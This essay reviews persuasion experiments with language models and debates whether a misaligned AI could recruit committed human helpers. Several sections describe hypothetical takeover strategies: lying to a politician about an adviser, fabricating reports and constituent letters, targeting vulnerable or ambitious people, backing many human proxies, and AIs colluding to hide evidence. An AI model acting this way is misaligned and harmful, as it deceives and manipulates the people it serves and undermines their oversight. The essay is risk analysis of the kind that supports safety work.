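# AI persuasion and committed action: what the experiments show about recruiting people

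## Opinions, single acts and lasting commitment

Research on AI persuasion measures how far conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change what people think and do. Most of the experiments concern politics, and the researchers mainly have elections and public debate in mind. Some writers on AI risk read the same results with another worry, that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could talk people into working for it. How much the experiments bear on that worry depends on how far a change of opinion is from lasting commitment. Someone who chats with a model for ten minutes may then rate a policy 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, while someone committed to a cause may work for it unpaid for a year and give up weekends and some friendships.

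### A ladder of outcomes

Several kinds of outcome lie between these two, and the word "persuasion" gets stretched over all of them. Suppose a town council plans to close the public library and a campaign wants to keep it open. A resident might respond in any of these ways, in rough order of what they ask of her:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated opinion | She tells a pollster that the library should stay open. |
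| Intention | She says she will come to Thursday's council meeting. |
| Token act | She signs a petition on her phone. |
| Costly act | She takes an unpaid day off work to speak at the hearing. |
| Sustained action | She staffs the library desk every Saturday for a year. |
| Coordinated action | She shares a rota with nine other volunteers, who cannot open the building unless she brings the keys. |

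A token act requires little time, money or risk, while giving up a day's pay is a real sacrifice. People don't always move in order from opinions to single acts to lasting commitment. A resident can give up a day's wages and then never act again, or shelve books for years without having much of an opinion about council budgets.

In the sense relevant to concerns about AI, a recruit is someone who keeps working towards another party's goal and whom that party can rely on. This requires the last three rungs: the work costs her something, it continues, and it fits in with what other people are doing. Committed action means all three together. Someone who signs a petition has helped, but nobody can rely on her for further work, and a hundred thousand signatures may sway a council even if none of the signers is a recruit.

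Campaigners also distinguish changing opinions from mobilisation, which means getting supporters to act. A campaign to save a library might try to change the mind of a neighbour who wants it closed, or mobilise one who loves it but has never been to a meeting. Research on social movements deals largely with mobilisation and what leads supporters to participate regularly.

### How a persuasion experiment works

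Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments that follow one pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. Those randomly assigned to the treatment group then discussed the issue with a model instructed to win them over to one side, for seven turns and nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Both groups then rated the same statements again.

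The attitude effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). People are assigned to the groups at random, so large groups start out alike in age, politics and temperament, and a gap between them at the end comes from the conversation. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be less reliable, because people often shift a little when they answer a question a second time.

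What the control group does also matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had control participants chat with a model too, about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Any effect of spending a few minutes with an obliging model therefore cancels out. Dropouts can still bias the comparison. If people who dislike the argument quit halfway, those who remain will look more persuadable than they are. In the 2025 experiments, 2 to 4% of participants left after being randomly assigned to a condition, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The researchers reran their analysis assuming that every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the main findings held.

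Both teams preregistered their studies, meaning that before collecting data they filed a record of the outcomes they would measure and the main analyses they would run. Without such a record, a researcher with six outcomes and several ways of analysing each can try them all and report only the most favourable result. Researchers can still add analyses later, but they label them exploratory, and careful readers wait for a second study to confirm them.

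Percentage points (pp) can measure changes in either attitudes or behaviour. If a chat raises average agreement by 10 pp, everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in ten may have swung from complete rejection to complete agreement. A 10 pp rise in petition signing means that ten more people in every hundred signed than in the control group. This is a behavioural effect, a change in what people do compared with a control group. An attitude effect and a behavioural effect of the same size are therefore not the same amount of influence.

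Where scales differ, say minutes of exercise in one study and a seven-point questionnaire in another, researchers convert to standard deviations. The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores around their average, and the standardised effect, *d*, is

*d* = (treatment average − control average) / standard deviation.

By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

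Some experimenters survey the same people again weeks later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that they can still measure, so an effect of 10 percentage points on the day and 4 a month later gives a retention of 40%. For a recruit, retention matters more than the immediate effect. Because experimenters pay participants to take part, the results show what happens once someone listens but leave open whether she would have listened unpaid.

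### Why intentions fail

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people do what they intend to do, usually by asking them whether they intend to do something and checking later whether they did. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports the results for exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Intentions predicted inaction much better than action. In the median study, 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of people who did not intend to act did so anyway.

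Some people who fail to act on an intention lack the money, skill or opportunity. Others have the means but don't act when the time comes. Among women who had meant to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done it, 70% said they forgot, and 45% of people who failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy. Prestwich and colleagues add that some intentions are too vague. Someone who resolves to lose weight without deciding what to do or when misses chances to start.

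People can forget what they meant to do within seconds. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. People who do start must then keep going despite competing goals, temptations and their own reluctance to check their progress.

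These obstacles add up when people make lasting commitments. Someone shown a petition form at the end of a chat has hardly any time to forget or reconsider, whereas someone who agrees to a Saturday shift could fail to turn up every week. Suppose each volunteer turns up 95% of the time and absences are independent. A volunteer then has only about a 7% chance of making all 52 Saturdays in a year. If a job needs ten such volunteers at once, all ten will be there on about 60% of Saturdays. Ordinary organisations cope by keeping spare people and chasing absentees, which somebody also has to do reliably.

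Stable intentions predict behaviour better than wavering ones. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that across seven studies of physical activity, intention and behaviour correlated at *r* = 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions had wavered. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none.) The gap between intention and behaviour is wider for harder goals. Intentions hold better when they come from a person's own beliefs than when they come from social pressure, according to Sheeran and Webb, and experience with a behaviour helps to steady them, at least at first. A person whom a chatbot has just persuaded has a new intention and no such experience, so on this evidence the intention is less likely to last. However, both reviews predate the chatbot experiments, and neither tested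 intentions of that kind.

A simple planning technique narrows the gap. In one experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, participants had to remember to collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half of them planned when, where and how they would collect it, in the form "if I reach this point, then I will do that"; the other half planned how they would spend it. In the first group 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% in the second. A chatbot can guide someone through such a plan in a minute or two, and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to do so in one arm of their 2026 petition experiments. However, collecting a coupon is a small act, and the technique addresses forgetting and vagueness. It would do less for a volunteer who no longer wants to give up her Saturdays.

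### What happens when experimenters change intentions

Surveys like these leave it unclear whether intentions cause behaviour. People who intend to exercise may also have free evenings and live near a gym, and living near the gym may be why they exercise. A better test is to change people's intentions at random and see whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 such tests. Each randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared the two groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intention by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36.

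The treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, or 0.55 times as much. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour. The ratio of 0.55 compares shifts in group averages, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the persuaded people acted. The ratio was lower when people had little control over the behaviour, and when researchers waited more than about eleven weeks to measure it.

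The true ratio could be higher or lower than this estimate. The analysis included only tests with a significant change in intention, so it probably included some chance overestimates of that change, which would make the estimated ratio too low. But a treatment may also have affected behaviour by some route other than intention, for example by serving as a reminder, which would make the estimated ratio too high. The ratio is clearly lower for exercise. McDermott (2016) cites a later meta-analysis of physical activity, by Rhodes and Dickau, in which intention rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15, a ratio of one third.

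Conner and Norman compare results of this kind (*r* between 0.08 and 0.18 in experiments) with the much higher correlations from surveys (0.40 to 0.48). This comparison is misleading because the survey figure relates behaviour to the strength of a person's intention, while the experimental figure relates it to whether she received the treatment, and the treatments changed intentions only moderately. The ratio is a fairer match for the survey figure, and Webb and Sheeran's 0.55 is almost the same as the average correlation of 0.53 that Sheeran and Webb give for 422 survey studies. For exercise the ratio is again lower, at one third, compared with the correlation of 0.41 that Yang, Li and Liu (2025) found across 92 studies in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*. So an intention that somebody else has produced seems to count for roughly as much as one that a person already had, or somewhat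 less, though neither can be relied on to lead to action.

*The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016), a meta-analysis of 204 experimental tests, is more encouraging for would-be persuaders. Treatments that improved attitudes raised intention by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38, so most of the effect on intention carried over to behaviour. This is evidence that changing people's minds can change what they do. But in the health theories behind these tests, an attitude usually means a person's view of doing a particular thing, such as going to a screening appointment. Experiments on AI and politics typically ask whether people agree with a policy, which doesn't commit them to any particular action.

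That difference affects behaviour. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, compared meta-analyses across many fields and ranked the targets of behaviour-change programmes by their effect on behaviour. Among psychological targets, knowledge came last, and general attitudes and beliefs did little better. Attitudes to a specific behaviour ranked near the top, just below habits. Educational programmes changed climate-related behaviour by only *d* = 0.09. Among social and practical measures, social support and easier access to the behaviour had the largest effects. The ranking compares broad categories, and a programme aimed at one target may affect several. Still, it suggests that the library campaign would fill its rota sooner by offering people a lift and a friend on the same shift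 than by sending a better leaflet.

Nearly all of this research concerns health, the environment and similar matters, where participants or their communities stand to gain. Nobody in these studies tried to get people to serve a stranger's purpose for a year. For that case, the figures are a guide to the stages at which people tend not to follow through on their intentions, but they probably overestimate how many people would follow through.

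### The disputed inference

The argument at issue fits into two sentences. AI changes people's minds. Therefore a misaligned AI could gain human helpers.

The first sentence has strong support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved opinions 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers, who moved them 6.9 points, and that its advantage extended to donations of real money. Together with the petition experiments, this is evidence that AI can change opinions and prompt token acts. If "helpers" means recruits, the second sentence is about the three rungs above token acts, and anyone who draws the conclusion needs a further reason to expect the effect to extend to them.

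## The case that a persuasive AI could recruit people

Writers who expect a persuasive AI to gain human helpers usually picture systems more capable than today's that can choose whom to cultivate. They imagine people consulting these systems daily for months or years, rather than in a ten-minute chat. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a main subject. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) asked how an AI might gain as much influence over people as a spouse has. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the comments. Two other essays, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, directly address an AI with its own goals.

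Put together, their arguments run like this:

1. Many people will trust an AI, because it has been useful to them or because they are attached to it.
2. An AI that people trust can change what they believe without winning an argument, partly by influencing their colleagues and what they read.
3. It doesn't have to convert average people. It can look for those who are easily swayed, ambitious or already powerful.
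4. It can back many such people at once and concentrate on those who make progress.
5. Some of them will do what it wants, at real cost to themselves and for as long as it needs them.
6. Therefore a misaligned AI could recruit people.

None of these writers defends every step. Barnes and Kokotajlo worry mainly about states, companies and movements that use AI to spread an ideology. Barnes judged persuasion, as a separate problem, to be perhaps a tenth as large a threat as misalignment. She also thought it reasonable to say that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in a quarter of catastrophes that resemble alignment failures.

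### Trust earned by being useful

Barnes first argues that evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to talk someone into an important action, because our ancestors had much to gain from manipulating others and much to lose from being manipulated. This fits the small effects of political canvassing and the little success of MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, though Barnes admits that good data are hard to find. They spend more time with a person than any campaign could pay for, and an AI could spend that much time too.

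Barnes describes three systems that would exploit this. An "assistant bot" gives accurate answers on everyday matters that users can check, and they then have an even chance of relying on it for matters they can't check and of letting it filter their news. A "companion bot" has an even chance, after some months, of forming an emotional bond with its users and influencing their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The third system is much stronger. Its users know that it may lie and fake its evidence, talk to it for as long as they like, and still have an even chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave each of the first two systems a 30% chance, and the third a 15% chance, of being feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called these "very made-up numbers".

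If people use an AI regularly, its persuasive effect also doesn't have to be permanent. As Barnes points out, the AI only has to persuade someone to come back before the effect wears off.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* applies the argument from usefulness to government. It describes a busy politician whose AI has given her excellent advice for years. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. So many of its surprising claims have turned out true that she has no special reason to check this one. The author thinks AI persuasion would look more like this than like a salesman's pitch, because the AI doesn't have to out-argue someone who has benefited from believing it. The author claims only that such an AI could get most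 people to do something "slightly crazy", like turning on a trusted adviser, and doubts that it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

Experiments support the first premise, that people will trust an AI, although the trust doesn't arise quite as the essay describes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discuss five of them with a model. Some participants got a model that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers treat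 the two models as equally persuasive in this condition. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

A good record still helped, and in the experiment that compared models with human advisers, it helped the models more. Participants in that experiment followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The finding on feedback matters most for the politician. She would learn quickly that a bridge had failed, and might trust the AI less if it had told her the bridge was sound, but she may never find out that an adviser she dismissed was honest.

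Rewarding people for accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. The paper also describes earlier work by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident. But all these participants were answering questions in a study, where changing an answer has almost no consequences, so the results are weak evidence about whether someone would give up a job or a friend on an AI's advice.

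### Influence through colleagues and sources

The politician doesn't rely on the AI alone, but her half a dozen seemingly independent sources all lead back to the same system. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately and has left much of his work to his own AI. She reads in a think tank's report, which an AI fabricated, that his foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. Constituents write to her about the issue he told her to ignore, but an AI wrote some of the letters. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest it can find.

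This is the second half of the second premise, and an AI could do much of it without lying. It could summarise a document selectively or leave a critic's article out of the morning briefing. The essay's author lists eight influences on belief, including a source's past usefulness, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and evidence. The author thinks a powerful AI could exploit nearly all of them. The hardest to exploit is a person's habit of checking claims, which the author expects few officials to have.

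Kokotajlo argues, in his reply to Barnes, that AI persuasion doesn't require a charming chatbot. His persuasion tools include systems that work out what moves an audience and feeds that decide what people see, both of which already exist. In his hypothetical scenario, each weekly hour of partisan media moves people 2 percentile points towards an ideology, AI doubles that effect, and one censor with AI assistants can do the work of hundreds. Ideologies with access to these tools would then spread at the expense of the rest and grow more dogmatic. A recruiter would have more sympathisers to choose from as populations drifted towards a cause, but the scenario doesn't explain how any of them would become active.

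*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The author replies that adoption is well under way: in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people probably can't be talked out of beliefs they have reason to hold. The author replies that an AI can present most requests to a politician as good for her constituents or her re-election. The third is that someone, perhaps a rival AI, will expose the lie. The author replies that tobacco executives kept maintaining that smoking was safe long after others had tried to correct them, and that a rival AI might collude or never see the evidence. Even if two AIs openly disagreed, the politician might not know which to believe. She could distrust both, but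 the author expects people who do so to lose out to faster competitors who don't.

One commenter found the comparison with human experts more reassuring, arguing that technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field and politicians trust them too much or too little, yet democracies survive. The author replied that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves, while an AI could reach many and do much of their thinking for them. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this.

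A politician who always follows an AI's advice is working towards the AI's goals, and the AI can rely on her, so she may count as a recruit without knowing it. But she follows the advice because she believes it serves her, so her deference isn't evidence that she would keep following it once it began to lose her votes.

### Choosing people who are easy to move

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes up the third premise, that an AI could choose whom to recruit. Its author concedes that converting adults is hard. Religions have grown mainly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers, because most adults already hold competing beliefs. An AI could start with children, as religions have done. It could also look for the minority of adults who are easily swayed. The author thinks such adults exist because of "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or deepen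 in long conversations with a chatbot. Some of those affected have damaged their own lives for nothing more than a feeling of historic importance. The author expects more capable models to affect healthier people too, and finds it absurd that a superintelligent AI would struggle to gather "vast hordes" of helpers.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) gives more detail, drawn from hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and other sites. Users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot founded discussion groups, published its manifestos and spread prompts meant to awaken more of them. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Some of these users did sustained, unpaid work for a cause that came out of conversations with an AI, which is the closest these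 essays come to evidence for the fifth premise. But Lopez found the personas' plans for replacing civilisation "very silly", and selected the cases because they were striking, so they can't show how common such users are.

It is also doubtful that anyone could direct these users. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same phenomenon, describes what spreads as a pattern of information that, like a virus, can't move or act by itself. If so, the users are passing it on as people pass on a chain letter, and nobody is in a position to send them new instructions.

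*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures on how rare such people are, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users called the model "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others asked it what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its words unchanged. The most common severe pattern, in which a conversation could badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300, or roughly 5,000 conversations in the sample. An AI that could search all its conversations for such people would find many, as the third premise requires. They might not make dependable helpers, though, since someone in a crisis may struggle to keep appointments or secrets.

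The essay's other candidates are people with power. Its author thinks the heads of leading AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets, because the job selects for optimism about AI and people tend to favour what they helped to create. An AI that won over one of them could reach almost a billion users and slip spyware into code that runs nearly everywhere. Persuading one such person could therefore achieve more than persuading a crowd, so an AI might need fewer helpers. The author's only evidence that these executives are unusually easy to manipulate is an impression of their characters.

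A commenter on the same essay suggested recruiting for skills instead. Five slightly above-average people with different abilities, who trust one another because they all trust the same AI, could be "a force to be reckoned with". This is one of the few passages in the debate that deal with coordination. In the commenter's experience, though, the young professionals who would be most useful, such as engineers and security experts, seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot.

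### Backing several human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that rivals would copy or guard against any new trick that worked, just as traders compete away an easy profit. A computer can be secure one minute and hacked the next, but people notice when something odd is going on and push back.

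The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries anyway with only human abilities, so a superintelligent AI should be able to help a human proxy do the same. If the friend answers that even dictators work within limits set by others, the author points to Stalin, who had enough control to get an atomic bomb built. If the friend credits luck, the author notes that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait for one too. Lenin and Hitler also wrote down their plans years in advance. Such open ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, which suggests that deliberate effort contributed to their success.

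It does suggest that, but it is weaker evidence of the odds for any one proxy. Suppose that 5,000 people in a country have this kind of ambition and one of them becomes dictator. Ambition was essential, but each person had only a 0.02% chance. The author accepts that most such people fail and proposes backing many proxies, as an investor builds a portfolio, and giving more support to those who make progress. If an AI backed 100 of them without improving their chances, there would be a 2% chance that the future dictator was among them. If its help raised each one's chance to 1%, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

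Most of the increase comes from the AI's help, and the calculation assumes that the help works. The proxies' chances of success are also unlikely to be independent. If one proxy's dealings with the AI came to light, investigators would look for others, and a single discovery could ruin many of them. The friend's point about adaptation is strongest here, because a larger portfolio gives society more chances to notice. The author grants that something like an efficient market for power has existed, but holds that it has failed against political geniuses in times of crisis. He or she also expects AI to bring crises such as mass unemployment.

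The great advantage of an ambitious proxy is that he wants power for himself, so he will take risks and work for years without the AI having to convert him. For the same reason, he may stop listening to the AI once he has power. The author suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but this leaves open how the AI would control the dictator.

### What the case needs to be true

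The case requires that the AI can find some people who will make real sacrifices to act, will keep acting, and can be directed, but it doesn't require most people to be persuadable.

Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. She suspects that professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less. A recruiter would have to change the beliefs that guide action, or find people like the would-be dictator who have their own reasons to accept the sacrifices involved.

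Dario Amodei makes the boldest case for the second condition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, predicts that much more powerful models could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, if they influenced their daily lives for months or years. He is describing a ruler who uses AI to keep a population loyal, and his evidence is that current models already produce attachment and delusions in some users. A recruiter would ask more of people than this kind of loyalty, which mostly requires them not to rebel.

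Amodei observes that people already do a great deal for others they have never met, so an AI could direct people without having a body. Most of those people work for an employer or organisation that pays them and notices when they don't turn up. An AI that relied on persuasion alone would have to make people equally reliable by talking to them.

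## The case that persuasiveness does not yield committed followers

Sceptics accept most of the experimental results. They doubt that an AI that wins over paid volunteers would do as well with people who are busy, suspicious or already devoted to something else. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, and the blogger Karthik Tadepalli both argued along these lines in the second half of 2026. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier had made a more general case against human gullibility in 2020. None of them was writing chiefly about recruits, but their arguments extend to recruitment as follows:

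1. An AI can persuade only people who give it their attention, which is hard to get and harder to keep.
2. People who do pay attention are vigilant. They check what they hear against what they believe and who is speaking, and they check harder when acting on it would cost them.
3. So persuasion mostly moves opinions that people hold loosely, or pushes people further in a direction they already favoured.
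4. Someone who works for a cause for a year pays the cost every week, so a persuader has to overcome the same resistance again and again.
5. If AI could do this anyway, campaigns, governments and extremists would be using it, and we would see the results. We don't.
6. Therefore an AI that is persuasive in experiments will not gain committed followers.

The first premise comes from Simon, the second and third from Mercier, and the fifth from Tadepalli. The fourth rests on the research in which people often failed to act on their intentions.

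### Attention comes before argument

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Better arguments do little to get attention. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people listen to a campaign and one listener in ten is persuaded, so the campaign wins over two people per 1,000. A model twice as persuasive would win over four, and no model could win over more than 20.

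The same limit appears in cost estimates. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though generating the text costs almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the experimenters think AI persuades best when people engage at length with arguments full of information, and that this may be very difficult to achieve in real life. They also expect psychological limits to how far anyone's beliefs will move. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise considers the effects outside experiments uncertain.

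Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the laboratory "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have signed up to talk, and he suspects that people willing to do so don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The model can write long, coherent paragraphs to readers who trust it by default, whereas a canvasser has to start a conversation before the person shuts the door.

All this applies best to a campaign that approaches strangers. People open a personal assistant by choice, perhaps several times a day, which is why the essays on AI risk are mostly about assistants and companions. But someone who asks for help with dinner won't necessarily sit through an appeal to quit her job, and if the appeals continue she can switch to a rival product. An assistant could hide its appeals in advice she has asked for, but that would limit it to requests that pass for such advice.

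### Believing without acting

In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier makes an evolutionary argument like Barnes's, and adds that gullible people would eventually have stopped listening. People still listen, so they must have ways of telling useful messages from harmful ones, which Mercier calls "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and cares about their interests. They can still accept a surprising claim if it comes with a good argument or from someone with a good record.

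Mercier answers the objection that people believe many false rumours by arguing that they seldom do much about them. In 1969 a rumour spread through the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were abducting young women from their changing rooms. Many people repeated it, but few did more than glare at the shops. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. Some of them left it one-star reviews, which is a mild response if they thought children were in danger. One man, Edgar Maddison Welch, went there with a rifle to free the children.

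Mercier finds a similar pattern in propaganda. Nazi radio broadcasts increased antisemitism where it was already strong and backfired where it wasn't. On this view, propagandists succeed mainly by telling people what they are ready to hear.

Welch is an exception to Mercier's rule, and a recruiter might need only such exceptions. He acted on a belief that others merely professed, and suffered greatly for it. But he wasn't a recruit, because he acted once, alone, and without anyone directing him.

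Two findings suggest that people are less vigilant towards AI than Mercier's account implies. Jones and colleagues found that people who got no feedback followed a model that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, said "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

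Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine whose views seem fixed. Arguing back would have strengthened their original opinion by making them think of reasons for it. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a message that people could not answer. A companion that seems to learn from its user might therefore meet more resistance than an unfamiliar chatbot, though this is speculation. Neither finding bears on Mercier's main claim, which is about beliefs that require sacrifice or risk to act on.

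Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in her interests and show her the evidence. An AI could become superhuman at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person, much as a market maker profits by arranging trades that suit both buyer and seller. This would work even on vigilant people, since there is no lie to detect. However, someone who helps because she benefits has a reason to stop when the benefit ends, so an AI that relied on such people would have to keep offering them good deals, as an employer does.

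### An advantage in facts

How AI wins arguments also gives the sceptics some support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested models against opponents including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and offered the experts cash bonuses of £1,000. The experts tied with the AI only after they were coached and the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster. *Language models are persuasive* argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that what is new is their ability to do this with so many people at once.

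Facts are a good way to change an opinion about a policy, but Albarracín and colleagues ranked knowledge last among the psychological targets for changing behaviour. The same experiments contain a partial counterexample: AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that the fundraisers were asking for fractions of a pound. Facts that persuade someone to donate 50p may not persuade them to give up their Saturdays.

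UK AISI reports that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. This may not matter to a campaign that speaks to each voter once, but a recruiter who wants lasting helpers has to keep their trust for a year, and visible errors would erode it. Covert manipulation carries a similar risk, because people who work unpaid for a year have plenty of time to notice it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that manipulated people, if they notice the change at all, feel "played" and can't make sense of their own motives.

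### Influential, but not in command

One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* likened AI to technical advisers, who are influential but whom the commenter wouldn't call "extremely persuasive". A government epidemiologist may persuade a minister to close the schools, but she can't get him to hide documents for her or work for her after he leaves office. He judges her advice one decision at a time, and the finance ministry and the teachers' unions advise him too.

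The commenter says this comparison holds only while leaders can still understand the issues, with help from advisers who argue against one another, and while the obvious course of action isn't disastrous. If AI speeds up events until neither is true, leaders will have to defer on a massive scale. The commenter also expects developers to restrict what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether the models are misaligned. This safeguard is uncertain, since the developers of a misaligned AI have already failed to shape it as they intended.

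The commenter then asked what catastrophe an AI could talk people into that human advisers would not have brought about anyway. The essay's author gave only one example, the dismissal of a trusted adviser, and suggested that many decisions might be harmless individually but catastrophic together. The answer gives little detail, but the danger it describes would remain even if the sceptics were right that persuasiveness does not yield committed followers. A minister who takes bad advice 20 times can do great harm without being committed to the AI that gave it.

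### What should we see if AI recruitment worked?

Tadepalli's main argument is that the effects of AI persuasion should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use models that beat expert persuaders. He finds no sign of these effects in the 2026 US midterms or on social media. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

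This is reasonable evidence about political posts, though OpenAI's first report dates from 2024 and covers much weaker models. It is poorer evidence about conversations, because most of these operations broadcast one-way messages, and Tomaino found that AI had no advantage over a person in that format. Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social media persuasion.

How much an absence proves depends on how likely we would be to see something. Let *p* be the probability we gave to AI recruitment being possible before we looked, and *q* the probability that a known case would exist by now if it were possible. After finding no case, the probability should be

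*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

*q* is the chance that someone has seriously tried, multiplied by the chance that we would hear of a success. For political persuasion both chances are high, say 95% and 80%, so *q* is 0.76, and someone who started at 50% should drop to about 19%. For recruitment, suppose the chances are 30% and 50%. Then *q* is 0.15, and the same person should drop only to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a large difference between the two cases.

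Successful recruitment is more likely to become known if it is large. A movement of 50,000 people would hold meetings and alarm its members' families, and journalists would write about it. Ten recruits would not show up in any poll or election result, though they might be discovered through a court case, an employer's investigation or an AI company's search of its own logs. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence against mass recruitment but poor evidence against a small, discreet group.

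Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users, and posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. He considers this more realistic than laboratory experiments because anyone using AI for a takeover would lie too. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention, and it only had to change their opinions.

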